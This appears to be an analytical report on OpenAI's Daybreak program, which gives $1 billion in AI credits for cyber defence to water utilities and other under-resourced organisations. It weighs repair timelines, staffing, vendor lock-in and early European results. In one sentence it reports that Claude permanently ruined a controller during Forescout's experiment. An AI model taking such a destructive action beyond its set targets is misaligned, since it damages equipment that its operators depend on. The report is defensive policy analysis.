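| Write a patch, or find money for a new controller | 2 | 2 | 52 | 52 |
| Install it | 3 | 3 | 78 | 78 |
| Total | 25 | 8 | 150 | 133 |
| Compared with a 22-week head start | 3 weeks late | 14 weeks early | 128 weeks late | 111 weeks late |

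AI saves 17 weeks in both cases. For the software, that is enough to meet a deadline it would otherwise miss, with time to spare. For the controller, it shortens more than two years of exposure by about 13%. A grant that halved the year-long wait for money would save 26 weeks, more than AI does.

Slow repairs are still a reason to start early, because each week saved means one less week of exposure, even if the repair comes long after attackers have caught up. But for equipment like this, the argument for acting early depends on how long replacement takes, and it would be equally strong if defenders had no head start in AI.

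The condition also applies only to flaws that attackers need good AI to exploit. Defenders had no head start on the exposed controllers that hackers attacked in July, and by the time OpenAI announced the program, it was too late to fix that weakness before the attacks.

For flaws that do require advanced AI, defenders have to repeat the work on a new deadline with every model release, because each new model may find flaws that the last one missed. OpenAI accepts this and recommends a continuous operation instead of a single clean-up.

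OpenAI's own experience shows how much labor that can take. In a recent security drive, it used its latest models to find and fix vulnerabilities across the company. It assigned more than 250 people to the work and treated it as urgently as a live incident. It also cautions that a fix recorded as complete may not have been independently verified in the running system. OpenAI needed hundreds of people even with its latest models and access to its own source code, which suggests that finding flaws was not the only hard part.

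Utilities are slower than software companies at most of these steps. POWER Magazine's contributed article *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026) contrasts the 15 minutes in which AI can exploit a vulnerability with the months that utilities take to recover. The article presents the views of Siemens Energy, an equipment maker with an interest in selling faster recovery. Recovering from an attack is different from preventing one, but both can involve ordering parts and scheduling equipment shutdowns, which AI does little to speed up.

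### What OpenAI is offering

The $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* pointed out, so an organization can't spend it on staff, firewalls or another developer's models. OpenAI wants recipients to use it within six months, by early March 2027. The program starts in the United States, and OpenAI planned to extend it to partner countries within weeks.

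It is unclear how much of the $1 billion is for AI alone. OpenAI describes it in one passage as "in subsidized Daybreak access", but in others says the sum also covers training, technical support and partnerships. The difference matters to organizations that need help from people more than access to a model.

OpenAI gives priority to operators of water, wastewater and electricity systems, along with state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits and the volunteers and small teams who maintain open-source software. Other organizations with limited security resources can also apply.

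Most would presumably start with Daybreak Blue, which uses OpenAI's general models. Daybreak Red gives approved organizations specialized models for more sensitive work, which OpenAI says includes advanced vulnerability research, checking whether an exploit works, and penetration testing, in which a security team tries to break into a system with its owner's permission.

OpenAI warns on its application form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, that applying does not guarantee eligibility, funding, access or a particular timeline. Mboizi (2026), in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*, reported that applicants must share extended personal information to prove who they are. OpenAI said individual users had to set up a physical security key, a small device that confirms who is logging in, by 1 September. These checks are sensible for tools that could help a criminal,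 but the paperwork is a bigger burden for a town hall than for a bank. The DropTimes' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment* noted that OpenAI had not published detailed criteria for judging independent open-source projects.

OpenAI is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) to test how to support small organizations. The center gives threat warnings and help during incidents to thousands of American public bodies, including utilities, hospitals and schools. The pilot lasts six months, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and combines access to Daybreak with guided training and hands-on help. Participants learn to check findings, decide which ones matter most and coordinate repairs.

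Help Net Security noted that OpenAI had not said how many organizations would be in the initial group. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* described a pilot for defenders in more than 40 states, but this seems to misread OpenAI's announcement, in which "40 states" describes who attended a meeting of utilities that week.

Before announcing the program, OpenAI responded to the July attacks on water systems by offering affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free API credits (an allowance for using its models through other software), along with access to Daybreak and technical help. It reported that teams had used the support to review code and settings, develop patches and confirm that they worked, without interrupting water service. It did not say how many utilities accepted, or whether the flaws they fixed were the ones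 the attackers had used.

### How far $1 billion goes

Two divisions give a sense of scale. OpenAI says that about 2,000 organizations and workspaces already use Daybreak. If they shared the money equally, each would get:

$1,000,000,000 ÷ 2,000 = $500,000

The number of water systems is much larger. In *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), an opinion article for CyberScoop, Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky count about 45,000 that serve 3,300 people or fewer. They also cite an EPA report for about 4,500 medium-sized systems and 450 large ones. The total is close to the roughly 50,000 community water systems, those that supply the same people all year, in the EPA's records. The 152,000 public water systems mentioned earlier include places such as campsites. An equal share for each community system would be:

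$1,000,000,000 ÷ 49,950 ≈ $20,000

Neither figure describes how OpenAI will allocate the money. Many of the 2,000 approved organizations are security companies, defense organizations or law enforcement agencies, and the program isn't mainly for them. Water systems have to share the money with electricity companies, local governments, banks and everyone else on the list, and thousands of water systems will probably never apply.

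Still, $20,000 would buy a lot of computing for a small network. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in on AISI's Zero Energy range used about $50 of computing, so the credit would cover about 400 runs of that size. A small utility would run short of staff to review the results long before it used up the credit. The same amount in cash would pay for a few months of a technician's time.

The value of the credits is hard to judge. The Next Web complained that OpenAI had not given a list price or said how large the discount was. "Subsidized" could mean free, like the credits after the water attacks, or just cheaper. If the subsidy covered half the price, a utility would have to spend $20,000 of its own money to use a $20,000 share. The program also costs OpenAI less than $1 billion if the company charges more for computing than it spends to provide it.

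Kramer and colleagues describe a bill by Senators Amy Klobuchar and Adam Schiff that would set cybersecurity standards for water systems and dedicate $600 million a year to meeting them. Spread equally over the same systems, that would be about $12,000 each, every year. The money would be for water alone, but it might pay for things that AI credits can't buy. The bill had not become law in October, when OpenAI was already taking applications.

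### A small utility with an exposed controller

A town of 2,000 people might have one water operator and a pump controller that a contractor connected to the internet years ago, through a cellular modem, so that the operator could check it from home. The controller might have no password, and its manufacturer might no longer support it. Hackers used this kind of weakness in July.

The table's left column lists the main repairs the FBI and EPA recommended after those attacks. The other two columns are rough judgments about what each repair requires.

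| Recommended repair | What it mostly needs | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the controller from the public internet | A technician, plus a secure gateway if the operator still needs remote access | Help with planning the new connection |
| Set strong, unique passwords | A few minutes for each device | Nothing |
| Let only known devices connect | Someone who can set up a firewall | A check for mistakes in the rules |
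| Turn the key switch to "run", which blocks changes to the program | A visit to the controller | Nothing |
| Check the control program for unauthorized changes | A trusted copy and someone who understands it | Spotting and explaining differences |
| Practise running the plant by hand | Staff and time | A draft checklist |
| Replace equipment that no longer gets security updates | Money and a planned shutdown | Help with keeping an inventory |

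None of these repairs requires AI. The first three would have blocked the simple methods used in July, and the town could complete them in days without waiting for new equipment. Replacing an old controller, as in the invented example above, may take years, but taking it off the public internet removes most of the danger from remote attackers.

The drawbacks of disconnecting it are mostly practical. Without remote access, the operator has to drive to the pump station, perhaps at night, or the town has to buy a gateway that checks every connection before allowing it. Manual operation needs someone who knows which valve to turn, but a town with one operator has a problem whenever that person is ill, regardless of its software.

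Daybreak's main functions don't fit this case well. OpenAI lists them as reviewing old code, analyzing suspicious activity, finding and ranking vulnerabilities, and developing and testing fixes. The town has no code of its own to review. Its most serious vulnerability is obvious to anyone who knows the modem exists, and the fix is to disconnect it. If Daybreak found a flaw inside the controller, the manufacturer would have to write the patch, and it no longer patches this model.

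An AI model could still explain the federal notice to an operator who isn't a security specialist, or check the modem's logs for signs that someone had already connected. It could also compare the running control program with a trusted copy. The FBI and EPA recommend doing this before anyone turns the key switch, because the switch locks in whatever program is there. An ordinary model could probably do most of this work, but someone may still have to search the site in person to find a modem that a contractor never recorded.

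Larger utilities have more to gain because they run billing systems, office networks and software written for them over decades, and some have staff who can act on what a model finds. Kramer and colleagues note that large and medium-sized systems serve most Americans but have not adopted the advanced security used in other critical industries. Daybreak could therefore help protect most Americans' water but do little for the 90% of systems that are small.

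Small utilities may benefit most from fixes made by manufacturers and open-source maintainers, because each fix protects every customer who installs the update, including those that never apply to OpenAI. Daybreak already has a project of this kind, Patch the Planet, in which the security company Trail of Bits reviews what the AI finds in open-source software and helps develop patches. The wide reach of such fixes is a good reason to include open-source maintainers in the program, and it would also be a good reason to include the companies that make controllers.

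### Staff, dependence and marketing

The most serious criticism concerns staffing. The Next Web argued that this kind of software helps only organizations with someone to read its output, and that most eligible organizations have no such person. A rural water authority with a better scanner, it wrote, "still has the same two engineers". It also cited its earlier reporting that patches had not kept up with the vulnerabilities found by Anthropic's Mythos. On launch day, Axios noted that many of these organizations need more workers who understand how to protect physical systems.

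OpenAI largely agrees. It wrote that access to models "is only useful if frontline defenders have the training and support", and training is part of the program. Training helps engineers who have time to learn, but it doesn't add staff. Services that OpenAI's partners run for customers may help more, because the partners read the output. The partners announced more than 35 products and services on launch day, but OpenAI described them as a way to reach large companies and did not say how many a small town could afford.

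Two organizations that represent the program's intended users welcomed it. Brian Calkin of the Center for Internet Security, which is working on the pilot, told Cybersecurity Dive that state and local governments are "among the most targeted and least resourced organizations in the country". Errol Weiss of the Health Information Sharing and Analysis Center said subsidized access could help bring essential security to hospitals. Both know their members well, but their organizations are working with OpenAI, so neither is a neutral judge of whether credits are the best form of help.

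The White House and Texas are running a pilot called Project Watershed 250, in which private security companies look for weaknesses in water systems and help fix them at no cost to the utilities. Kramer and colleagues consider it well intentioned but too limited to address the underlying causes. They want hands-on help for small systems, and point out that the EPA lacks clear legal authority to impose broad security requirements on water systems.

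The Next Web also warned that the program installs OpenAI's models inside the systems that run water treatment and regional banking. OpenAI doesn't explain in the announcement what customers will pay after the credits run out. A utility that has rebuilt its routines around Daybreak may find it hard to leave, and small organizations have little bargaining power.

This matters less if a team uses credits to review its code once and fix what it finds, because the fixes remain after the subsidy ends. A team that depends on Daybreak to watch its network every day will need to keep paying or find a replacement. OpenAI recommends continuous defense, which may well be the right advice for security but also creates longer-term customers.

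Mboizi suggested that partner products let companies keep their existing tools and avoid being locked in to a vendor. They would only partly prevent lock-in, because many of them would still depend on OpenAI's models. More usefully, Mboizi advised companies to find out before adopting Daybreak what data it can access, where a person has to approve its actions, and how they will verify a fix independently.

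Dependence on one vendor would be a smaller problem if the credits worked with several developers' models. Larger users already compare suppliers. Dylan Browne, who runs NATO's communications and information agency, said experience with the models would help the agency "evaluate competing solutions". A rural utility is unlikely to have staff with time for such comparisons.

The program is also good marketing. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and The Next Web argued that this gave it an interest in showing that powerful models come with visible safeguards. Six days after the launch, Sam Altman discussed Daybreak with some of the largest American power companies, including Duke Energy, Exelon and NextEra (Mak, 2026, *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense*).

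OpenAI has a reasonable argument for helping even profitable utilities. John McCarrick, its head of global energy policy, told Mak that utilities "cannot decide to spend a lot of money on technology" as big banks can. Regulators often limit the costs a utility can recover by raising rates, so even a profitable power company can have a tight security budget. A subsidy could help it start earlier than regulators would otherwise allow, but the limits will remain after the six months end.

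A hospital that uses free credits to fix a serious flaw is safer, even if OpenAI's motive is commercial. The motive matters more for how OpenAI measures success, because the company benefits when organizations sign up and use a lot of tokens, whether or not they install the fixes that benefit the public. The Next Web proposed judging the program by whether the 2,000 approved organizations become 20,000. That would be a good measure of reach, but the number could grow that much without anyone disconnecting a controller.

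### Uptake and results by early December 2026

OpenAI extended the program abroad within three weeks, announcing on 23 September that it would give Ukraine's government access to Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's national response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospitals, energy and telecoms.

Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on ‘Daybreak’ program to protect power grids* that OpenAI was pledging over $1 billion in subsidized tokens to support its agreement with Ukraine. This is probably the same global commitment rather than a separate $1 billion for Ukraine.

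Dmytro Kushneruk, Ukraine's consul general in San Francisco, expected the main benefit to be speed. People responding to an incident have to search thousands of log entries for the few that matter, and a model can do the first pass. He said AI gives "capable defenders" more leverage and is not meant to replace them. Ukraine has many such defenders after more than a decade of Russian attacks, but organizations without them have less reason to expect the same benefit.

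OpenAI expanded the program on 5 November with *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a security model it trained to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities without going beyond the targets that researchers set. Staying within those targets matters around machinery, given that Claude permanently ruined a controller in Forescout's experiment. A week later OpenAI launched two agent-based tools, one to automate penetration tests and one to prepare fixes faster, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersécurité : OpenAI enrichit Daybreak de deux outils d’IA pour traquer les failles* (2026).

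The most detailed results come from Europe. Zorz (2026), in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, summarized an announcement that OpenAI made on 17 November:

| User | Reported use or result |
|---|---|
| NATO's core institutions | Up to 300 billion tokens a month |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Found 4 vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, all since fixed |
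| ENISA and CERT-EU, the EU institutions' response team | Reviewed 27 software projects, and maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed |
| CERT Polska, Poland's response team | Helped find 6 vulnerabilities in the operating system of MikroTik network equipment, since fixed |
| Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation | Uses Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure |

The Polish result is the best evidence that the program can prevent attacks. The researchers checked the findings on real equipment, MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already seen. Any MikroTik customer who installs the update benefits, including organizations with no security staff. But those attacks began before the fixes were released, so defenders weren't ahead in this case.

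The 95% confirmation rate is also encouraging because it means about 84 of the 88 reports were real. Maintainers therefore wasted little time on false alarms, which can make automated scanners more trouble than they are worth for small teams. ENISA and CERT-EU used several developers' models, so the result can't be credited to OpenAI alone. Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026) added that, according to another outlet, the review covered source code and not applications in use. A confirmed flaw in source code may be hard to exploit once the software is running behind other defenses.

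NATO's figure shows heavy use but is little evidence of better security. EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not specified the period the figure covered, and "up to" suggests a peak month. OpenAI didn't accompany the figure with a count of the flaws NATO had fixed.

A comparison with NATO helps show how ambitious the six-month target is. At a hypothetical average price of $5 per million tokens, $1 billion would buy 200 trillion tokens. At 300 billion tokens a month, NATO would use 1.8 trillion in six months, so spending the whole sum would take about 110 users of NATO's size, or more if the price were lower. Training and partner services could absorb part of the money, but for the program to reach its target through small utilities, each would need thousands of dollars' worth of useful work and someone to supervise it.

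All the named European users are governments, national agencies or alliances with their own specialists. Their experience shows that capable teams can use these models to find and fix real flaws, which few people doubted. OpenAI hasn't made clear whether the $1 billion pays for NATO's use.

Much less information is available about the American organizations the program is mainly for. Three months after the launch, halfway through the six-month period for using the credits, OpenAI does not appear to have published how many small utilities it had accepted, how much of the $1 billion they had used or how many fixes they had installed. The MS-ISAC pilot should produce some of this evidence, but it also runs for six months, so its results may not appear before March 2027.
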